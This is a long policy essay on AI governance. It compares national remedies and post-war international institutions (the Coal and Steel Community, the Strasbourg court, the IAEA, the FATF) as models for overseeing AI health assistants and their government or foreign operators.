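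External audits could still be useful. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies marking only their own. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the four steps don't require the company to publish the findings. The controls are also aimed at cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems by accident. A health assistant that slanted its advice as its operator wished could pass all of these checks. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, and Congress could then decide who enforces them.

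### Repairs within one country

Reformers have proposed several changes that a national parliament could make by itself. One is public reporting, which helps people see abuse. A health service could publish how often the police ask for records and how often it agrees. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also want records of how AI systems reach decisions in government. Estonia goes further by letting patients look up online who has opened their medical files, so they can complain if they find an unfamiliar name. This works best against doctors who look at files out of curiosity. An interior ministry will probably demand an exception for its own searches, where the worst abuses would happen.

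Openness rules also need somebody to enforce them. Three watchdog groups sued over a Pentagon advisory panel co-led by Musk, under a law that requires such panels to meet in public. In November 2026, a US judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records and called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She has not yet ruled on whether the panel broke the law.

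An *independent board* that can revoke permission provides authority. Europe's health data access bodies will be able to revoke permits. In the imagined country, a board of doctors, judges and patients might be able to cut off the interior ministry's access within a day. It would need its own staff, a secure budget and members whom the minister can't dismiss. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews surveillance but can only advise. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to do much of its work.

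A law that sets up an emergency system can include a *sunset clause*, which fixes the date when the system closes and its data are deleted. The system then ends even if nobody has noticed any abuse, unless its supporters win a vote to keep it. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 worked roughly this way, and most of its temporary powers expired after two years. But legislatures can keep renewing the powers. The US Congress put an expiry date on some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then extended the best known of them until 2020. Sunset clauses are also useless for an ordinary health service, because nobody wants it to close.

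Having several suppliers for a public service makes it easier to leave any one of them, which helps the remedy come in time. The NHS needs more than two years to replace Palantir, but a hospital that already runs two systems could drop one in weeks. In the Anthropic dispute, however, the government could more easily punish a company that set limits because other suppliers were ready to take its place. Having several suppliers protects a public service from a company but does little to protect patients from the ministry that hires all the suppliers.

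### Foreign operators and the government itself

With these repairs, a country with honest courts could deal with most abuses by a company on its own territory. Foreign operators are harder to reach, but some change their products under pressure from a single country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks.

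Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to the police, was much less cooperative. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU and argued that European law did not apply to it. The Dutch regulator complained that the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's behaviour.

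Italy had leverage over OpenAI because the company wanted Italian customers, whereas Clearview had little to lose in Europe. Italians could also manage without ChatGPT for a month in 2023. But a country whose hospitals book every appointment through a foreign company's model could not manage without it for a week, and the company would know that. Such a country would do better to insist on a second supplier before it signs the contract, when it can still refuse the deal.

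National law also cannot prevent abuse that the government itself makes lawful. If a majority in parliament votes to let the police search medical records, public reporting will show the searches, but the courts may have to allow them. A constitution can forbid such a law, but only if judges are willing to enforce it and ministers to obey. Americans and most Europeans still have a good deal of this protection, as Anthropic's partial victory and the Medicaid rulings suggest. In a country where the ruler appoints the judges and owns the newspapers, a board or a sunset clause lasts only as long as the ruler wants it to. The fourth premise is truest in such countries, and their governments are also the least likely to let a foreign inspector read the access log.

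## What post-war institution building achieved, and under what conditions

After the Second World War, several governments agreed to let outsiders check what they did. Some of the bodies they set up could fine a steel company or overrule a minister. People who want cross-border institutions for AI cite these bodies as proof of the fifth premise, that such institutions can bind both firms and governments. Other bodies of the period could do little more than advise, and the most ambitious plan, to control the atomic bomb, was never adopted. The differences between these cases are the best evidence we have of what makes governments willing to give up power.

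### Bodies that could overrule their members

France and Germany had fought three wars since 1870, and by the third, fighting required enormous quantities of coal and steel. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting both countries' coal and steel production under a joint authority. He said this would make another war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". A country would struggle to build tanks in secret if its neighbours knew how much steel its mills produced and who bought it. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952.

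The six governments agreed to stop protecting their mines and mills with tariffs and subsidies. They also accepted the Community's High Authority, whose nine members took no instructions from any government and could discipline governments as well as companies. The Authority could tax coal and steel companies directly, demand their figures, block their mergers and fine them, and national authorities had to enforce the fines. Firms and governments could appeal to a new Court of Justice, which in its first judgment, in December 1954, struck down some of the Authority's pricing rules at France's request.

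The Authority was weaker in a crisis. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, it asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the national ministers refused. But the Community lasted until its fifty-year treaty expired in 2002, and the European Union, which grew out of it, took over its work. France and Germany have not fought again, though it is hard to know how much the Community contributed to that. American troops were also stationed in West Germany, and both countries feared the Soviet Union more than each other. West Germany also gave up less than it appears, because the Allies already controlled its heavy industry and it was exchanging their rules for ones that bound France as well.

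The European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953, covers how a state treats its own people, which is closer to the case of the imagined health ministry. Governments that join give up the final decision on whether their laws respect basic rights. Someone who has lost in the national courts can take her government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and the government has agreed in advance to obey the judgment. The court has no police to enforce its judgments. A committee of the member governments checks that each state complies, and the heaviest penalty is expulsion.

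Most governments have complied with the European Court of Human Rights most of the time. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), Moravcsik counted hundreds of cases in which a government had changed a law, reopened a trial or paid damages, on subjects that included wiretapping and the treatment of mentally ill people. In a later case, a Finnish nurse with HIV began to suspect in 1992 that her colleagues at the hospital had read her file. The hospital could not show who had opened it, because its system listed only the five most recent consultations and recorded the department rather than the person. In 2008 the court ruled that Finland had violated her right to a private life by failing to keep a proper access log.

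The court has much less hold over a government that is willing to leave. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case that exposed torture there. Greece left in 1969, before the other members could suspend it, and rejoined only after the officers had lost power. Russia often paid the compensation the court awarded but didn't change what its police did. The other members expelled it in 2022 for invading Ukraine. The strike organisers in the imagined country would have a real chance in Strasbourg only if their government wanted to remain a respectable European democracy.

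### Bodies that could mostly advise

The World Health Organization (WHO), established in 1948, has less authority than its name suggests. Its members can adopt regulations that bind every state except those that opt out in time. The current regulations require governments to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The director-general can then declare an emergency and recommend a response. The WHO cannot close a border, order a lockdown or vaccination, impose fines, or send investigators into a country without its permission. An international team studying the origins of COVID-19 did not reach Wuhan until January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases, and it went on terms that China had negotiated.

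Advice can still achieve a great deal when governments want the same thing. During the Cold War, the WHO coordinated the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, with vaccine from the Soviet Union and money and experts from the United States. This success is a poor guide to preventing a ministry from using an AI health assistant to watch its opponents, because the ministry gains from that surveillance, while no government had anything to gain from smallpox.

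President Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO, complaining about its handling of COVID-19, its lack of independence and its cost. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The organisation lost its largest funder and cut its budget by about a fifth. In an interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry predicted that bodies like the WHO would survive without the United States, though some would be smaller, poorer or more open to Chinese influence. People who design institutions often keep the powers weak so that big countries will join and stay, but the WHO's very weak powers did not keep the United States in.

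American judges in Nuremberg tried 23 people, most of them doctors, for crimes that included freezing concentration camp prisoners and infecting them with malaria and typhus, and convicted 16. Their 1947 judgment included ten principles for medical experiments, known as the Nuremberg Code, but the Code set up no institution. The first principle makes the voluntary consent of the subject "absolutely essential", and another allows the subject to stop the experiment.

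In 1931 Germany had issued guidelines requiring consent for medical experiments, but the doctors later tried at Nuremberg ignored them. The Nuremberg Code, which came out of that trial, had no means of enforcement either. In Tuskegee, Alabama, US government doctors went on withholding treatment from Black men with syphilis until a newspaper exposed them in 1972. Congress then passed a law that led to ethics committees with the power to stop a study. The Code mattered because doctors and legislators in many countries adopted its ideas, but this took decades, and enforcement still depended on national law.

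The Code would also give patients in the imagined country little protection, because it covers experiments and an interior ministry that searches medical records isn't running one. The right to withdraw protects patients less when they can see a doctor only through the app.

### Money and the bomb

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to prevent a return to the 1930s, when governments had devalued their currencies to take trade from one another. They created the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and what became the World Bank. Members fixed their currencies to the dollar, which the United States promised to exchange for gold at $35 an ounce, and agreed to consult the IMF before changing the rate. The main penalty for defying the IMF was losing access to its loans. France devalued in 1948 over the IMF's objections and could not borrow from it again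 until 1954.

Nobody had a comparable hold over the United States. Without consulting the IMF, President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August 1971, and the system of fixed exchange rates soon collapsed. The IMF and the World Bank still lend worldwide, and the United States still has enough votes to block the IMF's most important decisions.

Whether this counts as success depends on what "Bretton Woods" means. A historical review by the Carnegie Endowment cites one scholar who declared the system dead by 1949, another who thinks it only started in the late 1950s, and some who believe it continues today because the dollar still dominates. This disagreement makes it hard to draw lessons from the precedent.

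The attempt to control nuclear weapons began with a much bolder plan. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mine onwards. It would have inspectors everywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. It seemed to Moscow that the plan would force the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and abandon its own research while the Americans kept their weapons for as long as they judged necessary. Soviet opposition blocked the plan, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

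The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, asked for much less. It helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine, farming and power, and in return checks that they don't divert the material to weapons. It doesn't own reactors or disarm countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 made IAEA inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons and let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep theirs. The IAEA can report violations to the UN Security Council, where each of those five has a veto.

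This modest arrangement has done fairly well. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson credit an independent secretariat that combines political authority with technical skill. In 2003 the agency's head told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, although the United States did not want to hear it. He was right, but the invasion still went ahead. Backovsky and Bryson accept that American pressure on allies and rivals also did much to stop the spread of weapons. There have also been serious failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s, and North Korea expelled them, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

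### Why a strong country might accept rules

In 1945 the United States could have coerced most of the world, but instead it joined or led nearly all of the new institutions. Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that a country that has just won a great war can dominate the others, go home, or try to turn its temporary strength into an order the others will accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker countries that it won't dominate or abandon them, which it does by accepting limits on its own power. It gives up some gains now in exchange for a favourable order that lasts.

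An example with invented numbers shows how this bargain might work. Suppose a leading country can extract 10 a year from the others for three years. The others then catch up, and it gets only 2 a year for the next seven. Its total over ten years is 3 × 10 + 7 × 2 = 44. If it sets up shared rules while it is strong, and the rules still hold after it weakens, it gets 6 a year for ten years, or 60. It gives up 4 a year for the first three years to gain 4 a year for the next seven, so it accepts the rules.

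| How long the leader expects its lead to last | Total if it dominates | Total under shared rules | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 44 | 60 | Accept |
| 5 years | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
| 10 years | 100 | 60 | Refuse |

The leading country accepts the bargain only because it expects to decline. Ikenberry doesn't state this condition so bluntly, but trading present gains for future ones makes little sense for a country that expects both. Some people in the AI industry and in government believe that whoever first builds AI that improves itself will gain a permanent lead. A leading country that believed this would not expect to decline, so it would refuse the bargain.

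The leader doesn't have to be sure of keeping its lead to prefer domination. If it sees a 30% chance of keeping its lead for the full ten years, and otherwise expects to lose it after three, domination is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 44 = 60.8, slightly more than the rules. A modest chance of permanent dominance could therefore be enough to make the leader reject the bargain.

Ikenberry also argues that a bigger gap in power makes a settlement easier, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. AI might well produce a very large gap, but that gap might also look permanent, and in this example the expected length of the lead determines whether there is a settlement.

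It may be better to agree on rules before anybody has won. Suppose two countries are racing, and the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If each thinks it has an even chance, racing is worth 50 to each, and both should prefer rules worth 60 each. A country would refuse only if it were more than 60% confident of winning. But both could be 65% confident at once, and then both would refuse, although they can't both be right. The 1945 bargain came after the victory, but a bargain over AI might have to come earlier, while the likely winners are still unsure they will win.

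The other countries could also make domination less profitable. If they held the leader's takings below 6 a year, it would do better under the rules however long its lead lasted. They have some ways to do this. For example, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips is Dutch, and a large group of countries could jointly close their markets to the leader.

The example leaves out why weaker countries would agree to the rules. If the leader's gains came entirely from them, they would lose 60 with the rules and only 44 without, so they would do better to wait. Ikenberry finds it puzzling that they don't. The rules must therefore produce some additional benefit for weaker countries. In the late 1940s, western Europe got trade, dollars and protection from the Soviet Union. An AI institution would need to offer its members something comparable, perhaps dependable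 access to the best models.

The historical support for the theory is suggestive but thin. Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and only the last fits well. He thinks a similar bargain was possible in 1919 and attributes its failure largely to Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and to missed opportunities. He may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if he can attribute the cases that don't fit to the personalities involved.

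### Why a government might bind its successors

Moravcsik argues that governments let their own citizens sue them abroad in order to restrain later governments. A bargain between strong and weak states doesn't explain that choice. In 1950 many Italians, Germans and French people feared that communists or fascists might win office and abolish democracy from within, as Hitler and Mussolini had done. A future tyrant can pack a national court more easily than an international one. Voters and judges at home would also learn from a Strasbourg judgment that something was going wrong.

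An old and secure democracy has less use for this insurance but runs the same risk that foreign judges will strike down laws it likes. Moravcsik therefore predicted that new democracies, but not established ones, would want a strong court. He tested this on the negotiations of 1949 and 1950, counting governments as supporters only if they wanted both a court with compulsory jurisdiction and an automatic right for individuals to complain.

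All six new democracies (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) supported giving the European Convention on Human Rights a court with compulsory jurisdiction and a right of individual petition. Of the seven established democracies, only Belgium did, and it had changed its mind late. Luxembourg abstained on some of the measures, while Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden ended up opposing them, as did Greece and Turkey. British officials believed that their law already met the Convention's standards in all but trivial respects, but they worried that it would invite "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type" to bring cases. Britain signed only after making both provisions optional, and it did not accept individual petitions until 1966.

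This is good evidence against the idea that the great powers or the most virtuous democracies forced the Convention on everyone else. But it covers only what fifteen countries said in negotiations. France was one of the keenest supporters in 1950, yet it did not ratify the Convention until 1974 or let individuals use it until 1981. That delay is hard to explain if its government urgently wanted insurance. Simmons, in *Why Commit?*, looked at six UN human rights treaties and found little evidence that new democracies used them as insurance, although she finds the explanation persuasive for Europe. Moravcsik also accepts that insurance can't be the main reason the European system grew stronger later, when its members felt safer.

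The idea did predict one later development. A reform in the 1990s required new members to accept the court's jurisdiction and the right to complain, and the first three countries to ratify it were Bulgaria, Slovakia and Slovenia, which had all recently emerged from communism.

If Moravcsik is right, the first countries to join an institution that inspects health assistants would be those that have recently escaped an authoritarian government or fear getting one. A minister there might welcome foreign inspectors because she doesn't expect to stay in office forever. The United States and Britain would probably join late and reluctantly. Insecure autocrats can follow the same logic and help one another stay in power, as Moravcsik says they did through the Holy Alliance of the nineteenth century and the Warsaw Pact. A club of governments that shared AI surveillance tools would be a modern equivalent.

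### American power and absent peoples

Many scholars doubt that the rules themselves achieved much. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of how victors behave but doubts that institutions really limit a country far stronger than the rest. In a published exchange about Ikenberry's book, Jervis, Nau and Schweller discussed the counterargument that institutions change the incentives states face, partly through habit. But habit does not strongly constrain a country when its vital interests are at stake.

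Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, concedes to critics that American power was the "not-so-hidden hand" that built and sustained the system. In 1946 the Truman administration lent Britain money on condition that it make the pound freely convertible into other currencies. Britain did so for about five weeks in 1947 before its reserves began to run out. But the Americans had also wanted much freer trade than the Europeans would accept, and they moved a long way from their first proposals to get an agreement.

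The best test of an institution is what happens when its rules go against its strongest member. The United States dropped its promise to exchange dollars for gold when the promise became inconvenient. Since the first Trump administration, it has blocked the appointment of new judges to the World Trade Organization's highest court, disabling the court without leaving the organization. The two institutions that most clearly bound their members, the Coal and Steel Community and the Human Rights Convention, did not include the United States. American money and soldiers helped make western Europe safe enough for both, but their members were closer to equal in power.

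So the precedent supports the fifth premise for groups of medium-sized states. But it gives much less reason to think a shared institution can bind a superpower, and most leading AI developers are in the United States or China. A group of other countries might still do a good deal about their own health ministries.

Ikenberry told Maben in February 2026 that a collapse of the order as a whole had become more likely, because the American government was now trying to dismantle it rather than merely neglecting it. He still thinks the institutions are "very hard to kill", and expects countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea to keep many of them going.

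Most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule in 1944 and sent no delegates of their own to Bretton Woods. When these countries became independent, they inherited IMF and World Bank voting rules that gave the most weight to the richest members. In the 1970s they demanded a New International Economic Order with a fairer share of the gains, but did not get it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that many critics in poorer countries still accuse the two institutions of ignoring those countries' own paths to development.

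The Human Rights Convention let each government choose whether to extend it to its colonies. Britain extended it to 42 territories in 1953, but without the right of individual complaint. Kenyans whom the British held without trial in the 1950s therefore had rights under the Convention but couldn't take a case to Strasbourg. Moravcsik found that owning colonies doesn't explain how governments voted, since France and Belgium had empires and supported the court. Even so, the Convention gave people in the colonies less protection, and AI rules written by a few producing countries could similarly leave out most of the people who use AI.

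### How far the conditions carry over to AI

The post-war founders and today's advocates have some things in common, though their differences are larger. Both have had to deal with a technology or an industry that is dangerous in the wrong hands and too useful to ban, with governments that distrust one another, and with a few countries far ahead of the rest.

*The Second World War had just ended.* Tens of millions of people had died, the Allies occupied Germany, and several European governments were starting again from almost nothing. Politicians who had lived through this were unusually ready to give up powers that their predecessors would have defended. AI has caused nothing comparable. People who expect an AI treaty only after a crisis could cite the whole post-war settlement. However, the reform that the eastern European democracies hurried to ratify in the 1990s followed a largely peaceful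 change of government.

In 1946 the US government owned the American bombs and all the material for them, so Baruch could at least offer to hand them over. Private companies run much of today's AI, so an American president who wanted to make the same offer would first have to get the technology from its owners or get a law passed to restrain them. The Coal and Steel Community is the better precedent here, because it regulated private firms directly. But AI companies would be harder to regulate this way, because they can run a health assistant from another continent, while a coal mine has to stay where the coal is.

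Inspectors could also check physical things. Steel is heavy, and enriching uranium leaves traces that a laboratory can find on a cloth wiped across a wall. Backovsky and Bryson point out that AI is physical too, since it runs on chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. An agency could count the chips, which might show who could train the most advanced models. But it would learn very little this way about a health assistant, which needs relatively few chips. An official could delete the sentence about the smelting works from the assistant's instructions before inspectors arrive and restore it after they leave. Inspectors would need continuous access to the instructions and logs, preferably in a copy that the ministry couldn't alter.

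Post-war institutions varied in how quickly they took effect. The Coal and Steel Community, which had six members and a narrow subject, went from proposal to operation in just over two years. Eleven years passed between the Baruch Plan and the IAEA, and another thirteen before the treaty that made inspections compulsory for most countries came into force. Britain took sixteen years to let its citizens bring complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, which it had helped to write. Backovsky and Bryson warn that institutions for AI can't take as long to build as those for nuclear energy did. If one took as long as the IAEA, it would start work about a decade after the NHS's triage tool is due to reach every user of the NHS app.

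## Could international institutions for AI work, and could they be abused?

Governments have set up several international bodies for AI, but these can do little except study and discuss the technology. Apart from the European Union and, less directly, the European Court of Human Rights, no cross-border institution can make a company or a ministry change an AI system. Whether a stronger institution could work depends largely on what would happen when a member refused to obey it.

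### What exists and what it can compel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts review the evidence for governments, a role that UN News (2026) describes as scientific rather than regulatory. They can't demand a company's records or fine it. In a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, they found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing capacity behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). Many developing countries depend on technology they cannot inspect or audit, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). More than 40 sets of AI rules and guidelines exist, but hardly anyone tests whether they work. These findings support the claim that operators are few and hard for a single country to control, but they don't support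 the claim that a shared institution would control them better.

Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. António Guterres named the concentration of AI power as one of its main lessons, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, a Canadian research institute. Neither meeting obliges governments to act.

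The Security Council is the UN body that can bind every member state, for example by imposing sanctions. On 23 September France, as Council president, held its first meeting specifically on the dangers of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The meeting was a briefing, so nobody voted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions, Hürriyet Daily News reports. But a former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complains in IPS Journal that the only invited speaker from outside the industry was the scientist Yoshua Bengio. He or she also points out that the Council's mandate, which is peace and security, kept AI's social and economic effects off the agenda. A ministry that slanted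 medical advice would probably fall outside that mandate too. If it didn't, the United States or China could veto any action.

The United States and China scheduled a dialogue for November when they agreed on their channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump made clear that he would not share much, because he thought the United States was at least a year ahead. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

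Only one international treaty on AI is meant to be legally binding. The Council of Europe, which set up the European Court of Human Rights, opened it for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to the legal journal eucrim. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026. No other signatory had done so as of September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), so the treaty was not yet in force.

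Even in force, the treaty would require fairly little. A conference of its members would interpret it and monitor what they did, but could not try cases or impose penalties. Each country may also choose how to apply it to private companies. Norway will apply it directly, Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Portfolio cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Governments can claim to support human rights in AI as soon as they sign, whereas ratifying might mean persuading a parliament and rewriting domestic rules.

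### A call to explore an agency

The most ambitious recent proposal came from President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. On 21 September 2026 they published a statement that 22 leaders had signed, from 20 countries and the European Commission. According to the text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories want three things:

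1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

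The statement's word "explore" doesn't commit anyone to joining anything. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement sets no thresholds and creates no agency. It also leaves open who would enforce the "mandatory" tests. Stubb would like a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but is willing to consider other bodies so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN. Støre hopes the G7 and the British presidency of the G20 will take it up, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

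Capability thresholds would also do little about a slanted health assistant, since even an ordinary model can give patients false information about a drug.

The United States answered two days later at the Security Council, where Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future and that other governments should legislate for their own people, as Congress does for Americans. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports the speech at length. He had a point, because voters can dismiss a national legislature but not an international agency. But Kenya's president signed the call, and Congress is not accountable to Kenyan patients, even if they use American models.

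China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a global system with institutions, technical standards and emergency measures as soon as possible, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He accused "certain major Powers" of pursuing a monopoly and said that businesses, "especially tech giants", should submit to the law and public oversight, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. However, China had not signed the call when it was launched, and Fu wanted the system to rest on consensus, which would let any government block a decision against itself. Russia's representative said that states should decide on controls at the national level, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

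The United States refuses a global regulator, and China wants a system in which it could block decisions. Anton Leicht predicted roughly this of the great powers. A smaller group of countries could still set up an institution, if they can find a design that works without either power.

### What an institution might do

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert studies, concludes that asking which functions institutions for AI should perform is more useful than asking whether to copy an existing body, which is where proposals tend to start. Microsoft isn't a neutral party, because it would be affected by whatever institutions resulted. *International AI Institutions* likewise sorts the 49 proposals it reviews by function.

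Scientific assessment is the easiest function to agree on because it binds nobody, but it is harder to do for AI than for the climate. *International AI Institutions* cites researchers who point out that climate scientists have rich data, while people who study digital technology often depend on companies for theirs.

Common standards can achieve more, even without penalties. Under the civil aviation treaty, a country that departs from an international standard must notify the aviation agency of the difference. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) credits this rule with the standards' near-universal adoption, because every country can see who is not complying. A standard for health assistants might require operators to disclose who pays them and keep every version of the assistant's instructions.

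Inspectors can check whether an operator meets such a standard if they have continuous access. A court open to individuals lets a patient bring a case without her government's permission, which matters most when the government is harming her, but she can do this only if she knows about the harm.

Countries could also operate AI together, as European states run the particle physics laboratory CERN, with contributions tied to national income. A jointly owned health assistant would free member countries from dependence on foreign companies, but somebody else would have to inspect it because the members would be its operators. A post on Völkerrechtsblog takes up China's 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation and suggests giving the organisation both a consortium for computing resources and a facility for evaluating advanced models. Both would answer to one governing council, which might be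 lenient towards models that ran on its own computers.

### Compliance without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has changed laws in most of the world, although no treaty obliges anyone to follow its recommendations. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised, through the Task Force or its regional partners, to follow its 40 recommendations.

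Countries comply because they review one another and publish the results. A team of officials from other countries, such as prosecutors and bank supervisors, reads a country's laws and grades them against each recommendation. The team then visits for a couple of weeks to find out whether the laws work, for example by asking how many launderers the courts have convicted. The members discuss the draft report before the Task Force publishes it. A country with poor grades usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, the Task Force puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees a plan with it to fix the problems. Reviewers return to check the fixes before the country comes off the list. The Task Force calls on governments to take countermeasures against countries on a separate blacklist, such as North Korea and Iran.

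Banks often treat customers in grey-listed countries with more suspicion because regulators can fine a bank heavily for handling dirty money, although the Task Force doesn't tell banks to avoid those countries. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Some earlier studies of blacklists found no clear effect. Pakistan, which was grey-listed in 2018, passed several new laws and came off the list in 2022. Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, which all backed the Finnish and Norwegian call, have also come off the list.

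The lawyer Shlomit Wagman used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the Task Force's risk group. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that AI resembles banking more than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop it, compete fiercely and sell it across borders, and no company or government wants to hold back alone. She wants a broad coalition such as the G20 to agree on a few norms and turn them into tests of real-world outcomes, since rules about technical processes would be out of date within months. Independent panels, with members from government and industry, would then judge companies and states. Those that passed would gain trust and access to markets, and those that failed would face rising costs. She thinks this could start without decades of treaty ratification.

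Wagman's case is strongest on speed and on covering companies and governments together, but weaker on what would pressure them to comply. The Task Force can rely on banks, which fear the United States because they need dollars. AI has no obvious equivalent. Cloud companies could refuse to host a blacklisted operator, but the biggest are American, and the US government opposes global regulation. Wagman herself considers an understanding between the United States and China essential.

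In health care, though, customers could apply some of the pressure. Public health services are very large buyers, and a group of them could refuse to sign contracts with an operator that had failed its review. This might work even if neither superpower took part.

The Task Force has also been better at changing laws than at changing practice. By its own count in 2022, 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but many still struggled to use their new laws effectively. A health ministry could likewise adopt a good rule about access logs and not follow it. An official can also change an AI assistant's instructions in a minute, but the Task Force reviews each country only once every several years.

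### A slanted assistant from across the border

Suppose millions of people in country A use a health assistant that a company runs from country B. Diabetics in A can buy cheap insulin from a local factory or a more expensive brand from B. The company instructs the assistant to say, falsely, that the local insulin is unreliable, and B's government approves. If enough patients switch and the factory closes, B will control A's insulin supply.

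Researchers in A could detect the slant with test accounts, without anyone's permission. To prove that the company intended it, they would need the instructions, which are in B. Inspectors could read them there if B had agreed to let them in. Even without an international institution, A could require the company to store a tamper-proof copy of the instructions in A before selling anything there.

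However, A has an interest in the outcome. It might have invented the complaint to protect its factory, so the company would be right to want someone else to decide. Even a weak shared institution could help, because other countries are more likely to believe its findings than A's.

| Design | Who detects the slant | Who can order a change | Who hears an appeal | What happens if B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
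| Scientific panel | The panel, if outsiders or the company supply data | Nobody | Nobody | The panel publishes its findings |
| Common standards | A's regulator | A, on its own territory | A's courts | A can ban the assistant |
| Review on the Task Force model | Visiting experts, every few years | Nobody, but the members can list B | The members, when they discuss the report | Buyers elsewhere become wary of B's companies |
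| Inspection | Inspectors who can read the instructions | The inspectorate, if its members gave it that power | A tribunal, if the members set one up | The members can suspend the company together |
| Court open to individuals | Patients or researchers, who bring the evidence | The court, probably after years | A higher chamber of the court | Other members can press B or expel it |
| Joint operation | The shared operator's auditors | Its governing council | An outside court, if there is one | A uses the shared assistant instead |

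The Strasbourg court could hear a case only if B had signed the human rights convention. A diabetic from A would have to try B's courts first, then persuade the Strasbourg judges that B owed rights to someone outside its territory. In 2023 the court ruled that Britain had to respect the privacy of two people living abroad whose messages its intelligence services might have intercepted. In 2024 it refused to let six young Portuguese people sue 32 other countries over the effects of their carbon emissions. A case about false advice sent from a server in B falls between these two, so the result would be hard to predict.

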